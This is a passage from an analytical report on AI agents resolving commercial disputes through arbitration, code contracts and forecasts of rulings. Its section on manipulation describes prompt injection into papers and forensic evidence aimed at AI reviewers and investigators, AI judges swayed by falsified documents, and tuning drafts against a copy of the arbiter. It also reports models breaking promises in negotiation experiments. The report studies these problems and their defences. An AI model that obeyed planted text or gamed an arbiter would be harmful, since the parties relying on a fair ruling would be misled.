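The adjudicator's poor result is a reason to doubt that the threat of a hearing will keep agents honest. An agent lost 1 point for filing a complaint, then gained 3 if it won or lost another 2 if it didn't, so complaining was worthwhile only if it was more than 60 percent sure of winning. Few agents complained, and most cheats went unpunished. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the mediator and the adjudicator is large. That gap suggests that the dataset companies should put the money under a mediator's control before any dispute, so that the buyer doesn't have to go after it later.

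*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested the effect of a contract's form. Pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player started with no chips of its partner's colour, so it often needed its partner to pay for some moves. Without contracts, the models broke 32 percent of their promises to pay. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smallest Qwen model.

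In one version, the models negotiated a contract that became code and paid for the promised moves automatically. In another, the contract stayed in prose, and a separate AI judge reread the whole negotiation to decide whether the contract covered each move. Code contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished 79 percent of the time with a code contract, 61 percent without a contract, and 46 percent with a prose contract. The prose contracts covered about as many moves as the code ones, but models with prose contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, apparently because they treated everything as already arranged.

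On some boards, one player could reach the finish without help. On these boards, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Another type of contract, in which players promised each other a share of their final points, was often very unequal. On 39 percent of these boards, only one player received any points from the other. The software enforced whatever the models agreed to, so the split depended on how well they bargained. If the dataset companies put "pay the forecast share of the claim" into code, they would get the reliability of a code contract without having to bargain over a split.

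These results come from models well behind the best of December 2026, and each model played only against a copy of itself. The advantage of code over prose may shrink as models get better at keeping track of what they have agreed.

### When no court can enforce the ruling

In the experiments, software enforced the agreements. An arbiter may not be able to enforce a ruling that way, for instance when the seller holds the money and nobody can find the company behind the seller's agent. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden, 2020) sets out three conditions for arbitration to work without a state. Both sides must want to bring the dispute to arbitration, the loser must find it worthwhile to obey, and the arbitrator must have a reason to do the work.

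The ruling itself depends on what the loser will obey. Suppose ignoring a ruling would cost the seller 4,000 dollars in lost business. The seller will obey an order to pay 3,500 dollars but ignore one to pay 6,000. An arbiter who wants the parties to follow her rulings will therefore award no more than 4,000, however bad the labels are, and an honest forecaster will predict that. The forecast then reflects how strong each side is as well as who is right. Ferejohn and colleagues give the example of the Commission, which American mafia families set up to settle their disputes. It seems to have judged the families' relative strength and ruled accordingly.

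Arbitration can also make strength more attractive. In Ferejohn and colleagues' model, players can use resources to become strong before they compete for a prize, and more of them do so when arbitration is available. Arbitration lets them contest the prize without the losses of a fight, and strong players get better terms. For a company, becoming strong could mean moving its money out of reach or making itself hard for customers to replace. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) start from the same worry about international disputes, that making war less likely also reduces the penalty for provoking a dispute. Ferejohn and colleagues could not determine whether arbitration led to more or fewer fights overall.

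The arbitrator doesn't have to be powerful, though. By Ferejohn and colleagues' count, experts instead of kings conducted 50 of the 114 completed arbitrations between ancient Greek states. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, whose work they summarise, explain this by arguing that a legal order needs an institution to publicly classify conduct as acceptable or not, but can leave the punishing to ordinary people, who all know from the classification whom to punish.

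Suppose the dataset seller earns 200 dollars a month from each of 50 customers. If only the unhappy buyer leaves, the seller loses 200 dollars a month, far less than the 6,000 it owes. If all 50 stay away for a month, it loses 10,000. The other customers can't easily check the labels, and the seller will insist the buyer's software was to blame. But if the forecast is public, they only have to check whether the seller paid the forecast amount.

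Language models seem better at some kinds of collective punishment than others. Cutting ties with cheats came second in Ng and Shen's experiment, while paying to punish them came last because agents left the expense to others. Reputation was also weak in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Models that could see a new partner's recent record scored 32 out of 100, and those that could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners scored 23. Tewolde and colleagues note that a reputation system requires everyone to judge other people's disputes correctly. A trusted public forecast would make that much easier, but a seller that can reopen under a new name could still escape its bad reputation.

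### Racing to choose the arbiter

A predicted ruling can settle a dispute only if both sides accept whose ruling to predict. Suppose they haven't agreed on an arbiter. A court would give the buyer its usual 60 percent chance of a refund, one private arbiter would give it a 70 percent chance, and another 54 percent. The buyer's agent commits to settling only on the first arbiter's predicted ruling, 7,000 dollars, and proves to the seller that it has committed. The seller does better to accept, since going to court would cost it 7,200. If the seller's agent had committed first, to the second arbiter, the buyer would have accepted 5,400, because going to court is worth only 5,200 to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has thought carefully about which arbiter is better.

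Researchers call this a commitment race. If both agents commit before learning what the other has done, they end up in court and waste 2,000 dollars. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns that even a short delay in checking each other's commitments could cause this. Honest agents could have the same trouble if each has resolved to punish any demand it considers unfair. If their definitions of fairness differ slightly, each may see the other as a bully.

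*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how such a race might work and lists legal settlements among the things AI systems could bargain over. Before bargaining starts, an agent can commit to some limits on how it will bargain, find out what the other agent has committed to, or spend the time preparing. It may also choose not to find out about the other agent's commitments. If the seller's agent can't learn of a commitment by the buyer's agent, the buyer's agent gains nothing by committing early. But avoiding this information is risky, because the buyer's agent may avoid it too. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, so in this model both may lock in demands that neither would have chosen had it known about the other's.

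An agent can also discourage early commitments by sometimes refusing to give in to them. Suppose the buyer's agent considers 6,000 dollars fair and the seller's agent has committed to paying no more than 5,400. The seller would save 1,200 dollars compared with a hearing by paying 6,000, and 1,800 by paying 5,400. If the buyer's agent accepts the low offer slightly less than two-thirds of the time and otherwise goes to a hearing, the seller saves slightly less than 1,200 dollars on average, so it would have done better to pay 6,000. Each refusal costs the buyer only 200 dollars, but the policy deters commitments only if the seller's agent knows about it beforehand.

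The race is a limited problem for two companies under the same court. Neither can push the other into terms worse than it would expect from a hearing, so they are racing only for the money a settlement would save. Without a court, an agent could use the same tactics to demand much more, and a failed negotiation could end in something much more destructive than a lawsuit.

### Choosing the arbiter before a dispute

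The simplest way to avoid a race is to choose the arbiter before anyone knows who would benefit. A company that is the buyer in half its disputes gains nothing on average from an arbiter who favours buyers, so it has reason to prefer one who is accurate and cheap. But a marketplace that is the seller in 90 percent of its disputes already knows which side it will usually be on. Of the two arbiters above, the seller-friendly one would save it an average of 1,280 dollars per dispute.

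Prices can make up for some of this. If one sale in 100 leads to a dispute, choosing the buyer-friendly arbiter costs the seller an extra 16 dollars per sale, which it can add to the price. A buyer who knows about the difference can decide whether that arbiter is worth 16 dollars, but one who doesn't may pay the higher price and still get the seller-friendly arbiter.

AI developers may be better placed to choose than either company. DiGiovanni suggests they could put strong norms of impartial bargaining into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave, and let others audit it. A developer whose model represents both buyers and sellers has little reason to favour either side, and it can adopt such a norm long before any dispute. Agents from different developers might still follow different norms, and a developer that mostly serves large sellers might not be neutral.

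### Settling on the predicted outcome of a conflict

Agents may avoid a damaging conflict even if they have already made incompatible commitments. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems could bargain exactly as they would have otherwise but, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

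The same idea works for a lawsuit. In the earlier case, the buyer's agent won't accept less than 7,000 dollars in bargaining and the seller's won't pay more than 5,500. A hearing would leave the buyer with 5,200 dollars on average and cost the seller 7,200. If they have agreed to replace the hearing with its predicted result, the seller pays 6,000. The buyer is then 800 dollars better off and the seller 1,200, although neither has changed its limit. They only have to agree that a hearing would award 6,000 dollars on average, not that this amount is fair.

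The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another example, called a surrogate goal, which is meant to make threats less harmful. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about some new goal than about the original one. If the successor minded losing a worthless token a little more than losing its company's data, an extortionist would threaten the token. The successor would concede as much as it would have to protect the data, but if the extortionist carried out the threat, the company would lose nothing it valued.

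Agents won't necessarily agree to such improvements. If a forecast replaces the hearing, a failed negotiation costs nothing, so the seller no longer has any reason to pay more than 6,000 dollars. A buyer that could have negotiated 6,500 would lose by signing. The Center's agenda therefore discusses a condition called participation independence, under which each agent demands what it would have demanded if the other had not signed. This is hard to check because it depends on what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. A person couldn't check it, but programs that can read each other's code might.

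The agents could also disagree about which improvement to use. If one wants to go by a forecast of the court's ruling and the other by a forecast of a private arbiter's, they again race to commit first. Earlier work that the Center cites gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but it assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. The Center is still studying how far those assumptions can be relaxed.

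A more immediate danger is that a careless instruction will rule out accepting the forecast. If a company tells its agent never to take less than 7,000 dollars, the agent may have to refuse a 6,000-dollar forecast and go to a hearing worth 5,200. The Center reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, so the agent may not notice this problem by itself. The company could instead tell the agent to refuse anything below 7,000 while bargaining, but to accept the forecast if bargaining fails.

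## What has been built so far?

None of the dispute systems described here has AI agents settle disputes based on a predicted ruling. The closest product is a simulator from the American Arbitration Association that gives one side a non-binding mock decision. The services that already take cases mostly serve people and their lawyers, while the systems designed for agents are still proposals.

### Existing services

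The American Arbitration Association is a nonprofit that runs private arbitrations. In November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator, which handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. In the Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, Bridget McCormack, then its president, explained that it already had many awards of this kind to train the system on, and that the system would not have to assess testimony. Mondaq's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived at Least in Some Cases* puts the number of training awards at more than 1,500.

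Both sides must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. They upload their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises each side's case so that the parties can correct any mistakes. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The award is binding, and the association's *AI Arbitrator* page mentions no internal appeal, so a losing party would presumably have to ask a court to set it aside.

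The parties never see the draft award, so they get no prediction before the ruling. The Association could easily change this by showing them the draft a week before the ruling, so they could use it to settle. The draft would be a good forecast if arbitrators seldom change the result. McCormack said the Association could also consider removing the human arbitrator if users asked for that, in which case the draft would be the ruling.

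The system had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The Association reports that it resolves disputes 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent more cheaply, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) traced those figures to early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports another estimate from the Association, that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a much larger time saving. Neither estimate is strong evidence of how the system performs in real disputes.

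The Resolution Simulator uses the same technology to produce a mock decision. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced it in March for construction disputes. Dechert later reported a June opening, while the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page gives August and adds commercial disputes. One party uploads the material for both sides, checks the AI's list of issues, and receives an analysis with a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the other side owes nothing under the decision, so there is nothing to appeal. The page gives no usage figures.

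Two agents that wanted to settle would have to run the simulation enough times to estimate the odds, because a single run produces only one decision. The Association trained the Simulator on its own cases and awards, which should make it better at predicting its arbitrators' decisions than a general-purpose model, but the page doesn't report how often simulated decisions match real ones.

The Simulator also relies on one party to present the other's case. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* warns that the AI may reinforce that party's account of events, and that a richer party could use a simulated decision to pressure its opponent into a bad settlement. If both agents uploaded a single file they had agreed on and saw the result together, the Simulator would come close to the joint forecast that the dataset companies need.

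The same article compares the Simulator with SCC Express, a service of the arbitration institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce. Both parties must agree to use SCC Express. The institute then appoints a human expert, who hears from both and delivers a reasoned assessment within 21 days. The assessment isn't binding unless the parties agree by contract that it will be. They can also appoint the expert as arbitrator to confirm the assessment in an enforceable award.

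Of the existing services, SCC Express offers the best legal model for settling on a prediction. Its expert gives her own opinion on the dispute rather than a forecast of someone else's ruling, but if the parties have agreed that she will become the arbitrator, they can infer from her assessment how she is likely to rule. The service is slow and expensive for agents, since few 40-dollar disputes can justify three weeks of an expert's attention.

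Kleros, a blockchain arbitration project, has run for years and handles real disputes, including the 99 customer complaints on which it later tested language models. Software draws a panel of human jurors for each case. If a program on the blockchain holds the disputed money, it pays out according to the vote. A losing party can pay for an appeal to a larger panel. The parties don't receive a forecast before the vote, though Kleros has tried a prediction market on a judge's decisions in a small experiment about films.

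The Association's newest project for agents, the Legal Context Protocol, records agreements instead of resolving disputes. The Association launched it in June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, and founding contributors including Google, IBM and the payments company Circle. Before an agent pays for something, it retrieves the terms of the deal and computes a digital fingerprint of them, which is included in the payment record. If the seller later produces different terms, anyone can see that the fingerprints don't match.

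The Legal Context Protocol could help agents commit in advance to an AI arbiter's model version and instructions, though it neither rules on disputes nor predicts rulings. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". *Level 4*, a draft of the protocol's technical documentation, lets a seller publish its dispute clause with a fingerprint of the clause's text. If the clause included the arbiter's instructions, neither company could change them unnoticed. For numerous small sales, the draft suggests checking the goods before payment, because resolving a dispute afterwards would cost too much.

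### Proposals for agents

The most detailed proposal is the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*), which Stone (2026) published in September as an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months, and this one is an independent submission with no standing as an internet standard. An earlier Internet-Draft for agent disputes, the *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), was due to expire in April 2026.

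Under Stone's protocol, each company signs a document before its agent starts work. The document names a pool of arbiters, the governing law and the fees, which would prevent a race to choose the arbiter once a dispute begins. The contract for each purchase includes tests that the delivered work must pass. A payment service holds the money and releases it to the seller if the buyer doesn't complain in time.

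Agents can warn their companies about a problem, but only a company, or a delegate it has authorised in advance, can file a dispute. Software settles complaints about things it can check, such as forged signatures. Complaints about quality or unclear instructions go to a panel chosen at random from the pool.

| | AI panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size of transaction | up to 1,000 dollars | any |
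| Time to complain | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10 percent, from 1 to 100 dollars | 10 percent, from 50 to 1,000 dollars |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to a new panel of five, whose ruling is final. Panels can split the money. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. The instructions didn't name the state, so the AI panel refunds $175.

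Stone's protocol doesn't include a prediction, but it would be easy to add one. Silence now means the seller receives the full price. A forecaster could instead propose a split soon after a complaint, and silence would mean both companies accept it. The protocol would also supply data for the forecasts, because it keeps every ruling, indexed by type of contract, type of complaint and arbiter. Later panels must follow earlier rulings in similar cases or explain why they depart from them.

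The fees would need to change, however, because they discourage settlement once a case is under way. To file a case over the dataset, the buyer would pay 1,000 dollars. It would get all of that back if it won and half if it lost after presenting new evidence. Whichever side lost would also pay the arbiters 200 dollars. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the buyer expects a ruling to cost it 280 dollars and the seller expects it to cost 120, apart from the work of preparing the case. But a case can end early only if the buyer withdraws, and withdrawing after the evidence stage opens forfeits 750 dollars of the filing fee. Settling at that point would cost the two companies more than waiting for the ruling. Refunding most of the fee whenever both sides report a settlement would fix this.

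The draft is also inconsistent about what happens if the arbiters miss their deadline. One passage refunds the buyer, and another recommends holding the money and finding new arbiters. Stone developed the design in April with a panel of nine agents. Two of them dissented, putting the chance that ordinary contracts would contain good enough tests at 25 percent and at 35 to 45 percent. Stone cites a figure from Kleros that about 40 percent of its cases depend on ambiguous instructions, and wants a 90-day trial before any launch, with the system running alongside real transactions without affecting them. As far as the draft indicates, nobody has used the protocol for a real dispute.

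Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, has a less developed plan. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described it in an October 2026 interview, which EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) summarises. If someone disputed an AI agent's work, AI jurors or arbitrators would review it alongside human arbitrators and decide whether to release the payment. The system would run on Arc, Circle's blockchain network. Allaire mentioned staking, in which participants put up money that they can lose. He did not present the system as already available to customers. The article gives no details of appeals and does not mention forecasting rulings.

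### Forethought's sketch

Forethought, a research organisation, described a broader idea called "arbitrarily easy arbitration" in a 2026 sketch, but has not built such a system. It argues that many worthwhile deals never happen because a dispute would cost too much to resolve, and that cheap, neutral AI adjudicators could make them possible.

The process in Forethought's sketch would begin before any dispute. An AI would read the contract, confirm its interpretation with both sides and suggest clearer wording. If a dataset contract required "high-quality labels", for example, the AI might ask what error rate that allows. Public databases of earlier decisions would help the companies understand the likely outcome of a dispute before they signed. The sketch gives the parties a prediction only at this stage, and Forethought doesn't propose that they use it to settle a dispute.

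If a dispute arose, the adjudicator would collect documents and transaction logs, interview each side and accept further evidence. It would then consider the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent, common-sense morality and each party's own position, and simulate debates on questions where reasonable people might disagree. It would decide what was fairest and explain its reasons. Software could carry out the decision by releasing money from escrow and add a small penalty for evidence that was very probably fraudulent.

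A party that disagreed could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and could ultimately go to court. Auditors would also check a sample of decisions. These checks could also serve as random referrals if the auditors decided the sampled cases from scratch, without seeing any forecast.

The instruction to decide what is fairest could make rulings hard to predict, because two AI adjudicators might agree about the law but weigh it differently against common-sense morality. Companies that want to settle most disputes without a hearing would probably do better with narrower instructions, such as to apply the contract as written and use a stated error rate where the contract doesn't cover the issue.

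Forethought names several obstacles. AI systems may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, and they can't yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. Nobody can yet verify that a system is as neutral as the full version of the idea would require. Even if someone could, people would need time to trust it, and courts would have to recognise its decisions unless the contract enforced itself. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small disputes, or with purely digital ones, where evidence is easier to check. The dataset dispute would qualify because it is purely digital.

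It also suggests running an AI system alongside ordinary arbitration, with the same information as the human arbitrator, who would still make the decision. This seems the most useful of its proposed first steps. If the AI recorded a probability before each award, a few hundred cases would show how well it predicts real arbitrators. The figures published for existing services do not show this.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is also supporting work in the wider field through its Scaling Trust programme. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) envisions agents that find partners, negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. The research may produce tools that an arbiter could use, such as better ways to check whether an agent kept its side of a deal, but the programme doesn't rule on disputes.

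### What will the courts enforce?

An arbitration award is valuable because a court will normally enforce it without hearing the dispute again. It is uncertain whether courts will do the same for an award that an AI wrote, and the first reported decision on the question went against the award. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in ARIHQ v. Santé Québec, a dispute over about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in payments to a care provider. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline, but the legal sources he cited in support did not exist.

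The court concluded that the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had delegated his decision to an AI tool. It held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, so he had broken the procedure they agreed to. But Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), that he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked the tool to add legal sources, which he did not check. Even if that is right, the invented sources were the only legal authorities behind his reasoning. The court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days.

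The decision doesn't bar arbitrators from using AI. A court could still uphold an award if the AI's role was minor or the arbitrator had checked the sources. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec rule closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards, so judges elsewhere may find the reasoning useful.

The decision's implications are less clear for two companies that deliberately choose an AI arbiter. They couldn't complain that a machine had replaced the person they chose. But the court also worried that AI may be unable to exercise discretion and may have hidden biases, and those concerns apply whatever the parties agreed. French law is stricter and allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators. In the United States, it is an open question how much automation federal arbitration law permits, according to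 Bloomberg Government. LaPaglia v. Valve raised the question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role. Quebec's courts have since issued guidelines for their own judges stressing that judging must remain a human responsibility, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

For now, companies that want an enforceable award should have a human arbitrator decide the case and check any AI draft. Their agents also have reason to check citations, because under English law a party that could have discovered a false citation with reasonable diligence, but said nothing during the arbitration, may lose the right to challenge the award over it. Looking up a citation takes minutes, and an agent could check all of them.

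The risk of annulment also affects what a claim is worth. If a court sets aside the award in the dataset dispute and a new arbitrator hears the case, the buyer may still have a 60 percent chance of winning, but it has to pay for a second hearing and wait longer. An agent that predicts only the first ruling would overestimate what a hearing is worth to the buyer, especially if the seller is holding the money.

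Instead of relying on an arbitration award, the companies could sign a contract to pay a sum that a named forecaster calculates. None of the cases above tested such a contract, but courts have no obvious reason to treat it very differently from other contracts whose price depends on an outside figure. The Association points out that American law already recognises contracts that electronic agents form without a person reviewing the terms. A court could still refuse to enforce a particular contract, for example because one side misled the other about how the forecaster worked.

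A contract is harder to enforce than an award, because a buyer whose seller refuses to pay 6,000 dollars has to sue for breach. The companies could solve this by appointing a human arbitrator to record the agreed settlement as an award. She would confirm their agreement rather than decide who was right, so the objection in the Quebec case should carry less weight. The companies could also put the money in escrow, so that a court would be involved only if someone wanted it back.

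The seller might still argue that its agent had no authority to settle. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the Legal Context Protocol doesn't solve problems of agent authority. Stone's approach deals with this better, because the company itself signs the dispute terms before its agent does any business. For the dataset, the two companies could sign one agreement that names the forecaster and the human arbitrator, sets a limit on what their agents may settle without approval, and tells the escrow service to pay the predicted sum unless one of them objects.

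## How can the arrangement be manipulated?

An escrow service that pays out the predicted sum will pay it even if one side has tampered with the prediction. Agents can exaggerate their own forecasts or race to choose the arbiter. They can also interfere with the evidence, how the arbiter reads it, the forecaster, or the vote or public source that finally decides the dispute.

### The evidence

Forged records are the easiest problem to prevent. If the two agents exchange digital fingerprints of their logs every day, neither can rewrite an old entry without the other noticing. But a fingerprint proves only that an entry is old, so an agent that never checked the labels can still write "labels checked" in its log on the day of the sale.

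Selective evidence is harder to deal with, because every document may be genuine. Suppose 8 percent of the labels are wrong and the contract allows 5 percent. The seller's agent draws 20 random samples of 200 records, checks them all honestly and submits only the one with the fewest errors. That sample will typically have an error rate of about 4.5 percent, and an arbiter who doesn't know about the other 19 will probably rule for the seller.

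The companies can prevent this by agreeing in advance on how to gather the evidence. The contract would state how many records to test and who tests them. After delivery, a random number that neither side controls would determine which records are tested. The seller then couldn't submit the best of 20 samples, or take care only over the records it expects someone to check.

This works only for things the companies thought to measure. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that the decisive facts in disputes over AI are often in one side's models, logs and databases, so good claims fail or settle for lack of proof. They argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. For instance, a buyer who can't inspect the seller's labelling system might learn as much by sending it test records. An arbiter can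 also assume the worst about any record that a party promised to keep but can't produce. Neither remedy helps if the buyer doesn't know the record exists.

An agent can also shape the evidence while the contract is running. A seller's agent that knows the arbiter will read its messages can thank the buyer for "confirming" something the buyer never confirmed. The buyer's agent has to correct such messages promptly, or its silence will look like agreement.

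Manipulation can begin before anyone signs a contract. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, propose "choice of model" clauses, which name the AI model to consult if the contract doesn't cover some point. They expect companies to run a draft contract through the chosen model before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. If the seller's agent finds that the model would fill in a missing quality standard in the seller's favour, the agent has good reason not to mention quality.

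If both companies see the model's answer before signing and still leave the gap in the contract, they come close to accepting that answer. The contract could therefore require them to test the model together and record the result. Arbel and Hoffman note that even then, one side may dislike the answer and sign anyway, hoping the issue never arises.

### Text that sways an AI judge

Wording that has nothing to do with the merits affects how AI judges rule, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In one test, Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of 145 commercial contracts and described a dispute that depended on it. They asked models whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the other should. The two answers were inconsistent about 15 percent of the time.

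*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on AI judges, reports that some also prefer recognisable names to anonymous ones, side with majority opinion or give too much attention to irrelevant details. A large marketplace might therefore benefit from its name alone, so the arbiter should see only the words "buyer" and "seller". *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which programs that gave the same fixed answer to every question won surprisingly often on some tests scored by AI judges. Human judges can be swayed too, as they were by sympathy in the war-crimes case that Posner and Saran reused.

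Hostile text can do more harm than careless wording. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports that instructions hidden in scientific papers raised the papers' scores from AI reviewers, and did so more reliably after the attacker refined the instructions on a stand-in reviewer. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), text planted in digital evidence made an AI investigator leave out a relevant finding or report an invented one.

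Legal disputes add the problem of false authority. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested models on 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. They gave the models supporting documents with misleading changes, such as a different date on which a rule took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard anything that looked wrong, but the models tended to trust the documents over their own knowledge, and larger models were more prone to this. Most of the models were small and much less capable than the best models of December 2026, but the trend with size is a reason to test new models instead of assuming they are immune.

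An arbiter can avoid some of this by getting laws from an official source instead of relying on the parties' copies. That won't help with a trade custom or a private standard that has no official text.

The arbiter's operator can also screen the submissions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested AI judges against 15 kinds of attack and 8 defences. Asking a language model to look for manipulation balanced safety and usefulness comparatively well, and required one extra model call per submission. A judge's resistance to attack depended heavily on the model and its instruction template, so the companies would have to test their arbiter with the exact model and template it uses.

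Another defence is to put every submission into a standard form before the judge reads it, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes for grant applications. In the dataset dispute, a neutral program could reduce each side's case to a list of claims and the records that support them. This removes much of the persuasive wording, but the program itself has to read the hostile text, and it may drop a detail that matters.

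### Testing drafts on a copy of the arbiter

Running a copy of an AI arbiter is the best way to predict its ruling, but it also lets an agent manipulate that ruling. The agent can write many versions of its submission, run the copy on each and send the one that does best. None of the versions has to contain a false statement or a hidden instruction.

Suppose the arbiter may award any sum, and the wording of the buyer's submission moves the award up or down with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the claim, or 500 dollars on 10,000. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 independent drafts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The buyer gains

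2.5 × 500 = 1,250 dollars.

Limiting the number of drafts doesn't help much, because the best of 10 drafts still gains about 770 dollars, compared with about 1,620 dollars for the best of 1,000.

If the seller's agent does the same, it lowers the award by about as much. Either side would do worse if it stopped while the other continued. If each draft costs a cent to write and test, an extra draft is worth its cost until an agent has tried roughly 12,000. Each side then spends about 120 dollars, and on average the award is what it would have been if neither had searched. If only one side can run the copy, that side gains money at the other's expense.

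Some of the gain may be fair, since the best draft may just be the clearest. The companies could check this by showing the first draft and the best one to a human or an unrelated model. If only the original arbiter prefers the best draft, the agent has probably found a quirk of that arbiter.

An arbiter is harder to exploit this way if its awards vary on the same file. When chance moves each award as much as wording does, an agent that tests every draft once will often pick one that did well by luck rather than by being persuasive, and its gain falls to about $890. The agent can recover most of the lost gain by retesting the promising drafts.

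### Mixed and secret panels

A panel of several models should be harder to exploit than one model, but only to the extent that the models have different weaknesses. Arbel and Hoffman measured a similar overlap when they asked six models to work out the hidden clauses in 119 contracts. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.54, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If models' reactions to wording are correlated to the same degree, the best of 100 drafts gains the following amounts.

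| Who decides | What the agent tests drafts on | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One known model | The same model | 1,250 dollars |
| Average of six known models | All six | about 980 dollars |
| One secret model | Five other models | about 850 dollars |
| One secret model | One other model | about 675 dollars |

Under these assumptions, using a panel of six arbiters known to the agents removes only about a fifth of the gain from manipulation. Choosing one of the six at random after both sides have submitted their cases removes the same amount on average. Keeping the panel secret works better, but an agent can recover part of the lost gain by testing its drafts on several other models.

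Secrecy also makes honest prediction harder, because the agents can't run an arbiter they can't identify. The arbitration service could solve this by running the secret model on both final submissions and telling the two sides only the odds. It would have to publish a fingerprint of its choice beforehand to prove it didn't pick the model after reading the case. A marketplace with thousands of disputes could still learn from the answers how the model tends to rule, which a buyer with one dispute could not do. For the dataset companies, a single joint run on a fixed set of records seems better than an elaborate secret panel, because wording would have less influence on the result.

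### The prediction

If a market supplies the forecast, an agent can try to buy a better price. Take the small automated market from the earlier example, which can lose at most 69 dollars. Moving its price from the true probability p to some other figure q costs a trader, on average,

100 × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] dollars.

If the buyer's true chance of winning is 60 percent, pushing the price up to 80 cents costs the buyer about 10 dollars and raises the settlement by 2,000 dollars. If random referral causes the market to cancel four in five trades, the average cost falls to about 2 dollars.

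Other traders can push a manipulated price back, and they expect to earn what the manipulator lost by doing so. They need time to notice, though, and an expected profit of 2 dollars may not attract anyone. Settling on an average price over several hours would help, as would closing the market at an unannounced time. Making the market so large that manipulation never pays is much too expensive, because the sponsors would have to risk about 13,000 dollars on a 10,000-dollar claim, or about 66,000 dollars with random referral.

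A company with many disputes can skew a forecaster that learns from past rulings by influencing which disputes end in a ruling. Suppose a marketplace faces 50 claims with a 90 percent chance of success and 50 with a 30 percent chance. If it settles all the strong claims and takes the weak ones to a hearing, claimants will win about 30 percent of the rulings, instead of the 60 percent expected if every claim were heard. A forecaster that relied on that base rate would price a typical 10,000-dollar claim at 3,000 dollars instead of 6,000. A forecaster that read the case files would do better only if it could recognise a strong claim from very few examples.

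A company could also stage disputes between businesses it secretly controls. Under Stone's protocol for agent disputes, a hundred staged disputes over 10-dollar sales would cost about 100 dollars in filing fees, plus whatever the arbiters charge, and could produce a hundred favourable precedents for later panels. The protocol should count all the rulings from each pair of companies as one. Better still, forecasters could learn mainly from disputes that a lottery sent to the arbiter.

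### The vote or source that settles the matter

Polymarket is a prediction market where a lot of money depends on how disputes are resolved, and it uses a process much like a default settlement. As Wen and colleagues describe it, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and the outcome stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes.

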